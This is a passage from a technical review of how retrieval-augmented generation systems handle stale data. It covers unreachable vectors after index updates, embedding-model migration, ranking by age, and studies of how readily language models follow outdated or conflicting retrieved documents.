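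The team tested this on SIFT, a standard set of a million image vectors, by repeatedly deleting 5% of the vectors and putting them back. After 3,000 rounds, between 3% and 4% of the points were unreachable and recall had fallen by about 3%. That took about 150 replacements per vector, which few document stores would reach. But on GIST, whose vectors have 960 numbers instead of 128, a similar share became unreachable after only about two replacements per vector (200 rounds of replacing 1% of the points). Text embeddings typically have several hundred numbers, so they may be closer to the GIST case.

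Searching more thoroughly doesn't recover these points, because no path leads to them. A correctly updated chunk in a RAG system can therefore be in the database and never appear in a result. If 3.5% of chunks are unreachable, a search for a question that depends on five particular chunks has a 16% chance of missing at least one. Frequent edits and fixed-size chunking make this worse, because every shifted boundary adds another replacement.

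Xiao and colleagues propose a repair algorithm, MN-RU. To relink a neighbour of the deleted point, the standard method considers points up to two links away from that neighbour. If each point can have M links, this takes on the order of M³ steps per layer. MN-RU repairs only points that had links both to and from the deleted one. It chooses their new links from their existing links, the deleted point's neighbours and the new vector, which takes on the order of M² steps. MN-RU ran two to four times as fast as the standard method, and its best versions left fewer points unreachable, although the number still grew.

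The team therefore adds a backup index. After every 40,000 replacements, the system finds all the points it can reach in the main index, puts the missing ones in the backup, and from then on searches both. The operator of a smaller store can instead rebuild the index from time to time, since a newly built index almost never has unreachable points. Any operator can check for the problem by searching for each stored chunk with its own vector and counting the chunks that don't come back.

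Other indexes, such as SPFresh, Ada-IVF and Quake, don't depend on links between individual vectors. They group nearby vectors into clusters and compare a query with the contents of the closest clusters. A search can still miss a vector if the clusters become lopsided as their contents change, so these systems reorganise the clusters during updates. As Zhao and colleagues point out, they all start work only once the new vector exists, so they can't shorten the delay before that.

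### When the embedding model changes

Replacing the embedding model makes every stored vector out of date, even if no document has changed. Each model learns its own mapping from text to vectors, so a coordinate in one model's vectors has no fixed relation to the same coordinate in another's. The vectors may also have different numbers of dimensions. A query embedded with the new model therefore can't be compared reliably with documents embedded with the old one.

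The standard solution is to embed the whole collection again, build a second index alongside the first, and switch over when it is ready. For a billion items, Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, estimates that the embedding alone would take a GPU three to six weeks. Drift-Adapter postpones this work by translating each new query vector into the old model's space, so that the old index can go on answering. The translation g learns from a sample of documents that both models have embedded, by minimising the average of

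‖g(new vector) − old vector‖²

The function g can be a rotation, a slightly more flexible linear map, or a small neural network. In tests with a million texts, a network trained on 20,000 pairs kept 98% to 99% of the new model's recall and added eight microseconds per query. Searching the old index with untranslated queries kept only 59% to 72%. These lower figures are uncertain because the old model's vectors have 384 numbers and the new one's have 768, and Vejendla doesn't explain how the test compared them. The claimed hundredfold reduction in computing is also uncertain, because it assumes that re-embedding a million texts takes about 100 GPU-hours, while another estimate in the same paper is an hour or less.

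Even a perfect adapter would only return the same results as the old model, because it learns to reproduce that model's vectors. An operator could get those results by keeping the old model, an option Vejendla did not test.

The team behind CIPBench has since made that comparison. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, tested five kinds of adapter on 15 pairs of models. Only one pair, a small and a large version of the same Qwen model, had adapters that beat the old model, and by at most 0.0044 in recall. Everywhere else, switching to an adapter was worse than not upgrading. For an upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base on a million web passages, the results were:

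| Method | Recall | Passages re-embedded when measured |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 0.834 | None |
| Rotation adapter | 0.412 | Only the training sample |
| Best of the five adapters | about 0.56 | Only the training sample |
| Old index proposes 50 passages, new model ranks them | 0.878 | 26% |
| Re-embed everything | 0.881 | 100% |

The fourth method, called window re-ranking, embeds the 50 proposed passages when a question arrives, unless it has already done so for an earlier one. After m questions with K proposals each, the expected share of an N-passage collection that these questions have caused it to embed is at most

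1 − (1 − K/N)^m

For 6,980 questions, this gives 29%. The actual figure was 26% because popular passages come up for many questions. Early questions take longer because embedding 50 passages added 31 to 187 milliseconds on the researchers' GPU.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reusing the old index only defers re-embedding, because the operator can't retire that index until every document has a new vector. Vejendla concedes this too. The conclusion holds almost by definition for a fixed collection, but in a changing one, the operator avoids re-embedding the old version of any document that is deleted or replaced before the background process reaches it. The saving could be substantial for a news archive that deletes articles after a month, and negligible for a library of old court judgments.

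### Stores that condense their sources

Some systems save space or time by storing a condensed form of the documents, which makes a single fact harder to correct. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zhu, 2026) describes Streaming RAG, which handles fast feeds such as news and social media by keeping a fixed number of prototypes, about 100 by default. Each prototype is the average of the vectors in a cluster of similar items.

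The method discards information in several ways. It first compares each item with five topic vectors and drops the item if the average similarity is below 0.2. This penalises items about a single topic. An item with a similarity of 0.9 to one topic and 0 to the other four averages 0.18, so it is dropped. The method then merges the remaining items into the prototypes. A prototype that already represents 999 articles moves only a thousandth of the distance towards the next article, so a correction barely affects it. When all the slots are full, an item from a new topic has a 5% chance of displacing an existing prototype.

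The index takes in changes after every 1,000 arrivals. At the rates Zhu gives, 1,000 arrivals take about six minutes for Bitcoin transactions and nearly five hours for a news feed on its busiest days. The update rule, as Zhu writes it, adds and overwrites prototypes but never removes them, so a displaced prototype would stay in the index, much like an orphaned chunk.

In the news test, Streaming RAG reached a recall of 0.58 with 150 MB of memory, compared with 0.55 for a 1,024 MB index that received no updates. An index rebuilt in full after every batch scored 0.54. If the test had depended much on new articles, the rebuilt index should have beaten the one without updates, so the result is better evidence that Streaming RAG uses memory efficiently than that it keeps an index current.

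A language model computes internal vectors for every token as it reads a document, and a system can save these as precomputed memory to avoid reading the document again. Each token's vectors depend on all the text before it, so an edit near the beginning invalidates almost all the saved vectors after it. A cartridge is a smaller version of this saved state that the system trains to imitate the full one.

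In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) tested both forms with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. One experiment started with a cartridge trained on a single patient's record and added 13 more records, one at a time. Replay means mixing training material from earlier records into each update.

| How the cartridge stays current | Final accuracy | Cost of the last update, relative to training afresh |
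|---|---|---|
| No updates | 35.0% | None |
| New record only | 37.5% | About 1/15 |
| New record plus half of the earlier material | 51.8% | About 1/2 |
| New record plus all of the earlier material | 52.5% | 1.06 |
| Training afresh on all records | 46.4% | 1 |

The updates that used the least compute had almost no benefit, because the cartridge lost earlier records as it learned new ones. Half replay worked as well as full replay, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more, so it doesn't show that either is better than training from scratch.

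It takes less compute to leave the saved memory unchanged and give the model a correction alongside it. Shepard tested this on questions that required combining two facts, one of which had changed. The model used a single realistic correction only about a third of the time. When that correction was mixed in with 511 updates about other facts, the rate fell to 9%, or 24% if a retriever picked out the most relevant updates. Pasting the old text back into the prompt instead of loading the saved memory didn't help, so the failure isn't specific to precomputed memory.

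The wording of the correction made a much larger difference. The model used the correction 93% of the time when it stated the question it answered. But the model also accepted a false value 88% of the time when the update stated the question, so anyone who can write such updates can largely control the answers.

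## What happens when old and current versions are stored side by side?

A knowledge base can hold an outdated version of a fact even after every update has finished correctly. Operators often keep earlier versions to answer questions about the past, and other documents may repeat an old value that no edit to the original will reach. When a question arrives, either the retriever has to rank the current version above the old one, or the reader has to recognise which version is current.

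### Why both versions match the question

For the question "Who is the chief executive of PayPal?", similarity search gives sentences naming Alex Chriss and Enrique Lores almost equal scores, because nothing in the question favours either name. *TempRetriever* (2025) attributes the problem to the design of standard dense retrievers, which compare embeddings but have no explicit way to represent time. In a clinical example from *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), a cancer patient has switched from one drug treatment to another. When asked for the patient's current status, the system gives both the old and new treatments a similarity score of 0.8.

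A re-ranker reads the question and a passage together, so it could take a date into account. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 re-rankers do, using 7,316 questions about changed facts. Each question had one correct passage and 50 wrong ones, which were either outdated or current but unhelpful. Every question and passage had a date attached. On questions that explicitly asked for the latest fact, the re-rankers scored between 24 and 66 out of 100 on mean average precision, which measures how high the correct passages rank.

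Between 84% and 98% of the passages that the re-rankers wrongly placed above the correct one were outdated. Outdated passages were probably also the majority of the 50 alternatives, so part of that figure reflects how the researchers built the test. The effect of a question's wording is clearer evidence of a problem. The best model, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, scored 66.3 when a question asked for "the most recent" head coach of a club, and 58.5 when only the present tense implied that the question was about the current coach.

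### The HoH benchmark

Ouyang and colleagues built HoH to measure how storing old and current versions together affects answers. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 using a diff tool, which finds changes between versions of a text. It found 3.7 million pairs of old and new sentences. In most pairs, both sentences stated the same fact in different words. Simple rules removed three quarters of the pairs, including those that differed only in spelling or a pronoun. A small language model, trained on hand-labelled examples, then removed 86% of the rest.

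For each of the 134,000 remaining pairs, Llama-3.1-70B wrote a question with an old and a new answer. Automatic quality checks removed about a quarter, leaving 96,124 questions. About 4,300 of these received more than one new answer as the facts kept changing. One question asks who is Master of the Horse, a post in the British royal household that passed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde. Others are less natural, such as one that asks which opponent the Jamaican football team had just played when someone last updated the statistics on its page.

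The researchers put old and current versions of the articles into a mock search engine and counted how often each kind appeared in the results. One setup used ordinary keyword search, and the other also lowered a page's score as it aged.

| | Current page in top 5 | Outdated page in top 5 | Current page in top 50 | Outdated page in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 87% | 88% | 96% | 97% |
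| Keyword search with decay by age | 70% | 50% | 83% | 65% |

Decay by age, which lowers a page's score as it gets older, removed many outdated pages from the results, but it also made the search find the current page less often, by 17 percentage points. This is probably because a page can be several months old and still correct, so the decay ranks it below newer pages about something else. Retrieving more pages doesn't make up for the loss, because the top 50 results with decay include the current page less often than the top five without it.

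Embedding search did not separate current from outdated versions either. In the default set-up, the time-weighted engine returned 20 pages, which included the current page for 78% of questions and an outdated one for 59%. An embedding model called bge-m3 then chose five passages from those pages. These included the current passage for 73% of questions and an outdated one for 55%, so the model kept each kind in about 93% of the cases where the engine had returned it.

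Ouyang and colleagues also tried two retrievers designed for questions about time. TempRALM, which adds a time score to the similarity score, cut the outdated share from 55% to 24% but cut the current share from 73% to 47%. MRAG, which handles a question's subject and its time separately, cut the outdated share to 6% and the current share to 32%.

### What the reader does with both versions

To test the readers separately, the researchers made sure that the current passage was always present. The prompt gave today's date and the date of each passage, and told the model to use the most up-to-date information. It also contained distracting passages, which were on a similar topic but did not answer the question. On HoH's scale, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, the scores with two distracting passages were:

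| Reader | Current passage only | Current and outdated passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.7 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.1 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o (1,000 questions) | 88.4 | 62.8 |

When an outdated passage was added alongside the current one, the largest Llama model's correct answers fell from 93% to 81% and its wrong answers rose from 4% to 15%. Increasing the number of irrelevant passages from one to six lowered its score by only about one point. The outdated passage presumably does more damage because it looks like a proper answer to the question. Retrieving it without the current passage is worse still, as the next section explains.

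The order of the passages changed the scores a great deal. These are the results when the prompt held only the current passage and the outdated one:

| Reader | Newer passage first | Older passage first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 71.4 |

The Llama models did better with the newer passage first, while GPT-4o and especially Qwen did better with it last. The Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern when they wrote longer answers. Sorting passages by date takes little compute and can help, but the best order depends on the model, so an operator who changes models needs to test it again.

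Ouyang and colleagues also measured whether the models could tell current from outdated text. They showed each model both passages with a proposed answer and asked whether that answer was up to date. Qwen2.5-7B rejected the outdated answer only 41% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 59% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B answered a question correctly 93% of the time when it had judged both the old and new answers correctly. When it had misjudged both, it was right 25% of the time and wrong 73%. This suggests that better judgement about dates would lead to better answers, but the link may also exist because some questions are easier in both tests.

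All of these readers date from 2024. *Re3* (Cao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2 from late 2025, on HoH questions, giving it dated passages and an instruction to prefer the newest. It answered 59% correctly, although retrieval had found the current evidence for 79%. It therefore failed on at least a quarter of the questions for which it had that evidence, unless the exact-match marking rejected some good answers. The marking also doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the 59% isn't comparable with the scores above.

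The best models of 2026 probably do better. GPT-5.6 Luna's score of 93.5% on recently changed facts, described earlier, suggests this, but that test used live web search and different questions. Outdated pages may also be harder to recognize in HoH than in ordinary use, because they are earlier versions of the same articles and differ from the current ones by as little as a word, whereas old material on the web often looks different from new material.

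### Ranking by age

The usual way to favour newer text is to add a bonus that shrinks with age:

score = α · s + (1 − α) · 2^(−a/h)

Here s is the similarity between the question and the passage, a is the passage's age, and h is the half-life, the time it takes the bonus to halve. The weight α sets how much similarity counts. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (Grofsky, 2025) uses 0.7 for α and 14 days for h by default. The agent program OpenClaw uses a half-life of 30 days, according to *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

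The table applies the formula to two invented searches on 1 April 2026, with α at 0.7 and a half-life of 30 days. BRAF is a gene whose mutations affect the choice of cancer treatment.

| Question | Passage | Similarity | Age in days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs PayPal? | 2024 article naming Chriss | 0.82 | 500 | 0.574 |
| Who runs PayPal? | February 2026 announcement naming Lores | 0.80 | 57 | 0.640 |
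| Does this patient have a BRAF mutation? | Genetic test result | 0.90 | 200 | 0.633 |
| Does this patient have a BRAF mutation? | Yesterday's blood pressure reading | 0.50 | 1 | 0.643 |

The bonus helps in the PayPal search, where it ranks the current name above an outdated one that is slightly more similar to the query. In the medical search, however, it ranks an irrelevant reading above a test result that is still valid. If the patient has several recent readings and the system passes on only the top few passages, the test result may never reach the reader.

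The bonus also helps only temporarily in the PayPal example. As the announcement ages, its bonus shrinks towards zero, and the ranking goes back to depending on similarity alone. With these numbers, the article naming Chriss returns to first place in mid-June, 133 days after the announcement, unless someone adds a newer document about Lores. With Grofsky's half-life of 14 days, it returns to first place after 62 days.

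Multiplying similarity by the age factor, instead of adding a bonus, avoids that reversal. Every stored passage then loses the same proportion of its score each day, so two existing passages never swap places. But multiplying penalizes age much more heavily. The genetic result would score 0.009 and the blood pressure reading 0.49. In a ten-item example from Wei and colleagues, the item most similar to the query, a little under two half-lives old, ranks third with the additive formula and ninth with the multiplicative one.

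A single half-life can't suit both blood pressure and genes. *Not All Memories Age the Same* therefore gives each kind of fact its own shelf life τ and multiplies similarity by

freshness = e^(−(a/τ)^κ)

where κ controls the shape of the decline. In its example, the patient's treatments have a shelf life of 98 days, so a treatment that began ten days ago has a freshness of 0.90. A genetic result with a shelf life of decades would keep nearly all of its weight. The method depends on the system sorting facts into the right kinds and estimating a sensible shelf life for each.

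Grofsky tested the additive formula on 4,500 published descriptions of software vulnerabilities, using five questions that asked for the latest vulnerabilities of a given type, such as SQL injection, a way of attacking databases. Ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant record in the top ten. The formula did so for two of the five questions with its default settings, and for three with α lowered to 0.3. The share of relevant records in the top ten fell from 84% with similarity alone to 76% with the default settings and 68% with the lower α. Five questions are too few for precise estimates, but the trade-off resembles the one in HoH. On a much denser log of 850,000 computer logons, the default settings failed completely, and finding the newest events required a half-life of three days and an α of 0.3.

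Many systems apply the age bonus only after similarity search has produced a shortlist, so the bonus can't help a newer record that the search left out. In Grofsky's test, a shortlist of the 50 most similar records excluded the newest relevant one for four of the five questions. Wei and colleagues address this with TANGO, an index that uses the combined score for similarity and age during the search itself.

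A cruder method is to retrieve passages and sort them only by date. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns that this can sacrifice relevance, and that a model told to favour recent statements can still select the wrong value.

But the loss on older facts isn't inevitable. An and colleagues compared several ways of making Qwen3-Reranker-8B use dates. For the unchanging facts, they gave questions and passages random dates, which a good re-ranker should ignore.

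| Method | Changing facts | Unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|
| Default instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| Added time score (TempRALM) | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| Further training on both kinds of question | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Optimised instruction | 77.7 | 61.0 |

The optimised instruction came from having a language model study the re-ranker's mistakes and rewrite its instruction, then combining versions that were good at different tasks. The result matched the time score on changing facts and lost nothing on the others. Unlike a fixed formula, a re-ranker that reads the text can apparently learn when a date matters. It still needs the retriever to find the current passage, and that passage must have a correct date.

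### Discarding the older of two conflicting passages

Re3, the system by Cao and colleagues, combines an encoder that takes account of time with a filter that removes outdated passages. The encoder first extracts the year, month and day from the question or document, leaving blank any part that is missing. It turns them into a time vector, in which months and days of the year lie on a circle so that December is close to January. From this vector it computes a set of multipliers γ and a set of shifts β, which adjust the ordinary embedding e:

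new embedding = (1 + cγ) · e + β

The constant c, set during training, controls the strength of the adjustment. Each coordinate has its own multiplier and shift, so a date can change the parts of the embedding where time matters and leave others nearly unchanged. Training includes documents about the right subject but with the wrong date, and penalises the encoder if it places them too close to the question.

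The filter uses a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to read all the passages the encoder retrieves together and extract the facts relevant to the question in the form entity, relation and value. When two passages give different values for the same entity and relation, the filter keeps the value with the latest publication date. A passage gets +1 for supporting that value, −1 for supporting another and 0 if it isn't involved, and the filter removes passages with a negative total. In one HoH question about the film *Hollow Man 2*, the passages gave approval ratings of 17% in September 2024 and 20% in August. The filter removed the August passage but kept one from the same month about a different film, whereas a cut-off by age would have treated both August passages alike.

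Most of the evaluation used 1.3 million examples that language models had written from public records of New York traffic collisions, COVID-19 statistics and US weather forecasts. The percentages of correct answers, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the reader, show how much each component contributed:

| | Neither part | Filter only | Encoder only | Both | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic collisions | 58.3% | 58.5% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 82.6% |
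| COVID-19 | 84.4% | 84.9% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 85.2% |
| Weather forecasts | 49.8% | 54.4% | 84.5% | 87.3% | 69.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the encoder. Most of these questions name a date, such as the weather in Shreveport on 30 November 2025, and the encoder is good at finding documents about that date. Choosing between two chief executives when the question has no date is a different problem. The HoH questions are closer to that problem, and the encoder had no dates to use there. The filter alone raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.4%, a useful but modest gain.

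Cao and colleagues found that TempRALM and MRAG made no difference on the same HoH questions, because they too had no date in the question to use. Ouyang's team had found large losses with both, so the effect of these methods evidently depends on how a developer sets them up.

The filter sometimes misses a conflict. For a question about the weather in Shreveport, it removed three of the older forecasts but kept those from 27 and 28 November, which gave highs of 49°F and 48°F, and the reader answered with the older figure. The filter also adds 1.66 seconds to each question, but the reader then has 58% less text to process, so the total time rises only from 3.2 to 4.0 seconds.

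A more basic limitation is that the filter always prefers the latest publication. Cao and colleagues assume that sources are authoritative and questions are about the present. Because the filter compares publication dates and not the dates on which facts take effect, it could have used PayPal's February 2026 announcement to pick Lores as the company's current head before he took over. For a question about who ran the company in 2024, it could remove the correct evidence. A system that records which version replaced which when it stores them doesn't have to make this guess for every question. A later section covers methods for recording this.

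### Retrievers that are out of date themselves

An embedding model learns from text collected up to a certain date, and this can affect retrieval even when the stored documents are current. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) gives the example of a retriever trained on 2018 data, which has learned to place "current US president" near passages about Donald Trump. From January 2021 to January 2025, such a retriever would have favoured outdated passages over current ones, because the outdated ones matched what was true during its training.

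Words also change their associations. "Corona" and "vaccine" appeared in very different contexts after the start of 2020, so an older model would place them near the wrong texts. Models also have little data on names that barely existed when they were trained. Shah and colleagues cite research showing that dense retrievers do well on famous names and much worse on rare ones. The retrievers may match the type of answer needed, such as a place, but return a passage about the wrong place. A new company's name is rare for any model trained before the company became known.

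Most direct measurements of how models handle new names come from entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right entry in a database. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020) tested a linking model on mentions of 50 subjects whose Wikipedia articles were new that year. The model got all 19 right where the text used the article's exact title, but only 14 of the other 31. *EDIN* (2022) found that when known entities appeared in contexts newer than a model's training data, the share of its links that were correct fell from 82.0% to 75.9%, though it still found almost as many of the mentions. These models are several years old, so the results are a better guide to the kind of error to expect than to its size today.

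Keyword search needs no training to match an exact name, so a new product name becomes searchable as soon as a document containing it enters the index. Many systems therefore run keyword and embedding search together and merge the two rankings. This helps them find documents about new things, but HoH shows that keyword search is no better than embedding search at telling an old version from a new one.

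It also seems reasonable to store a definition, such as "X is a battery manufacturer founded in 2026", with the chunks that mention X. *Entity Cloze By Date* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that language models predicted sentences about unfamiliar entities better when given a short definition, though it did not test retrievers.

The more thorough remedy is to keep training the retriever on new text. Training only on recent material makes it forget older associations, so Shah and colleagues recommend training on the data in date order while mixing in earlier examples. However, each new version of the model produces vectors that don't match those already in the index, which is the problem described in the previous section.

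## Can an outdated document override what the model already knows?

When retrieval returns only the outdated version of a fact, the model has no current version in the prompt to compare it with, so the right answer can come only from what the model learned in training. That knowledge may well be correct, because the model's training data can be more recent than the documents in the knowledge base.

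### How a reader weighs memory against text

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and both its training and the words in the prompt affect the result. It has no separate step for choosing between memory and the prompt. To measure how much each one matters, researchers give a model a statement that contradicts something it has learned. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models this way. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland was London and then asked for the capital, so the answer "London" would come from the prompt and "Warsaw" from memory.

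Larger models generally gave the memorised answer more often, and most models gave it more often for countries that people write about a lot. Adding a fluent passage that supported the false claim pushed every model towards the prompt's answer, by 19 percentage points for the median model. The wording of the question had an even larger effect. In one Qwen model, replacing a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. A rate measured with one prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict how the same model will behave with another.

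Some small models seemed to follow the prompt only because they had learned no answer that conflicted with it. Several had never learned who wrote the books in the test, for example. A fair test must first check that the model can answer correctly on its own.

Earlier studies disagreed widely about how often models follow a supplied text over their memorised answer. One found that models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time, and another found that models followed the text about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the quality of the text. The first study swapped names in existing passages, which left details that still fitted the original name, while the second used fluent passages written to support the new answer.

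Jeripity Venkata also tested newer models on 450 facts, such as who directed a film. When given one sentence containing a false answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. When the models answered from memory before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second set-up, well-known facts were harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick changed 85% of its answers about obscure subjects and 54% of those about famous ones. An ordinary RAG prompt is more like the first set-up, because the model sees the passages before it answers.

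It would help if documents overrode a model's memory more easily for facts that tend to change, but the evidence on whether they do is conflicting. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes work with the DynamicQA dataset, in which changeable facts were the hardest to override. A study with another dataset, MuLan, found them easier to override than stable facts. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, reproduced both results. With DynamicQA's facts, the text given to Llama 2 changed 73% of its answers about stable facts and 58% about changeable ones. With MuLan's facts, the figures were 70% and 80%.

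The datasets define change differently. DynamicQA counts Wikipedia edits, and more than half of its changeable facts had only two edits, which may have been corrections. MuLan uses relations that really do change, so it is probably the better guide. But when Dey and colleagues tested three sizes of the newer Gemma 3 model on MuLan, changeable facts were easier to override in only one size.

### The stale-document poisoning study

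Ahmed and colleagues used advice that had once been correct, whereas most of these experiments use claims that were never true. They collected 317 reversals, in which an official source had replaced one answer with another: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One medical reversal concerns beta-blockers, which doctors used to prescribe routinely after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally. A legal one is the 2024 US Supreme Court decision that ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

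Each model first answered every question without any documents. The researchers kept only the questions it got right, added one outdated document, and asked again. They counted an answer as poisoned if it was no longer correct, which excludes errors the model would have made anyway. Some poisoned answers were vague, but most gave the old advice.

The "document" was a single line giving a year and the old recommendation. In the neutral version, the line began "Retrieved documentation from" and the year, with no instruction about how to use it. On the medical questions, adding this line turned 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 53 correct answers wrong (30%) and 19 of Qwen2.5-7B's 51 (37%). Because the samples are small, the true rates could plausibly range from about 20% to 44% for Llama and 25% to 51% for Qwen.

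Adding the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation" raised the rates to 66% and 75%. In each model, 19 more answers became wrong and none improved. Without the instruction, describing the line as the "most current" documentation raised Qwen's rate to 61% but hardly affected Llama's.

The next table shows all four domains. "Told to follow" means the prompt included both the instruction and the "most current" label. GPT-5.5 presumably received the same prompt. Qwen's neutral medical rate is a point lower here because the set of questions differs slightly.

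| Model and prompt | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, neutral | 36% | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, told to follow | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, neutral | 30% | 17% | 16% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, told to follow | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, told to follow | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, told to follow | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
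| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

Neither greater size nor greater knowledge protected the models. GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly on its own, yet it lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It did much better in the other domains, but those samples had only 15 to 46 questions. Overall, the models were most resistant in software, perhaps because the web contains many warnings about outdated commands.

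For the "told to follow" figures, the researchers instructed the model to prefer the document to its own knowledge, so a model that gave the old answer was following instructions. The neutral rates are better evidence of misplaced trust. But many working RAG systems also instruct the model to rely on the retrieved text, so the higher "told to follow" rates may be closer to what their users would get.

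Ahmed and colleagues also replaced each outdated medical line with a current one in the same format. Six Qwen and Llama models then answered 86 or 87 of the 87 questions correctly, including 97% to 100% of those they had previously got wrong. The models' readiness to follow a document therefore corrects wrong answers when the document is current, but introduces errors when it is outdated.

The smaller Qwen model could partly recognise outdated recommendations. In a separate test, the researchers gave it each medical recommendation with its date and the date of evaluation, and asked whether the recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. It labelled 86 of the 87 current recommendations as current, but only 10 of the 87 outdated ones. It called most of the other outdated ones uncertain. Yet when it had to answer the question by following the document, it gave a wrong answer in 36 of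 49 cases where it had called the document uncertain.

A program could therefore use Qwen's labels as a safeguard by removing every recommendation not labelled as current. This would have discarded 77 of the 87 outdated recommendations and only one current one. The researchers did not test this, and it would not work with every model. Llama labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the current ones.

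### Publication date and end of validity

A document's date shows when it was written, but not whether its advice still applies. A guideline from 2015 may still be in force, while one from 2023 may already have been withdrawn.

To separate the two, Ahmed and colleagues selected 50 reversals for which official sources gave a clear end date. They kept the document, the question and the two answer options fixed, and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The old answer was right on the earlier date, when the old advice still applied, but wrong on the later one. The table shows how much less often each model chose the old answer on the later date, with a perfect score being a drop of 100 points.

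| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 points | 18 points | 42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 points | 30 points | 28 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 points | 100 points | 100 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 points | 94 points | 100 points |

With dates alone, the two large models switched correctly on only six or seven of the 50 items, but they did so on at least 47 if the prompt stated when the advice stopped applying.

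The task is harder with publication dates alone, because the model has to recall that the advice changed, and when. With an end date, it only has to compare two dates. The experiment therefore shows that a publication date leaves out the information the model most needs, which is when the advice stopped applying, and that a large model will use that information if the system supplies it. It doesn't show that models ignore dates.

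Ordinary dates help when they reveal an obvious mismatch. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked models who held a position on some past date and gave them a passage about the current holder. GPT-4o wrongly took its answer from the passage 15% of the time when the passage included dates, and 40% of the time when the researchers removed them. Qwen2.5-72B did so 64% of the time with dates and 88% without them.

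These passages, which were newer than the date in the question, lowered accuracy by an average of 48%, compared with 18% for outdated passages in questions about the present. A knowledge base that keeps only current versions may therefore mislead the model when someone asks about the past.

Ahmed and colleagues also examined how the large models use the date internally. They used activation patching, which copies some of a model's internal numbers from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. The two prompts differed only in the date of the question, so the advice still applied in the first run and had expired in the second. Copying the numbers at that date from the first run into the second moved the model's preference back to the old answer. In Llama-3.1-70B, this multiplied the odds of the old answer, relative to the current one, by about 2,500. Copying the numbers at the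 document's own date changed almost nothing.

That result is little more than a check that the method works. The researchers copied the numbers at the first layer, before the model had done much with them, so the effect should be about the same as typing in a different date. Where the date starts to influence the answer is more informative. The share of the effect that had reached the position where the model produces its answer was three quarters by layer 39 of 80 in Llama and 80% by layer 63 of 80 in Qwen. The early part of the effect came mainly through attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different words.

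The same attention components also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number had passed a threshold. The models seem to check for expiry with a general comparison, which fits the finding that they do well when they have an end date. This part of the study used only 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already switched answers as expected.

### Removing outdated documents before the reader sees them

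If readers follow whatever they receive, an operator can try to keep outdated documents from reaching them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker on an index with one current and two outdated documents for each question. It takes the four documents most similar to the question and gives each a score:

score = 0.5 · similarity + 0.5 · recency + 0.1 · supersession

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. The last term is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about one version replacing another, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the share of wrong answers with similarity search alone and then with the re-ranker.

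| Domain and reader | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64% → 54% | 67% → 66% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% → 61% | 75% → 71% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 61% → 56% | 60% → 57% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% → 53% | 49% → 51% |

With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced wrong answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points. Without dates, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document and did worse than plain similarity search. Stamping every document with its import date could cause this problem, because an old file imported yesterday would look new.

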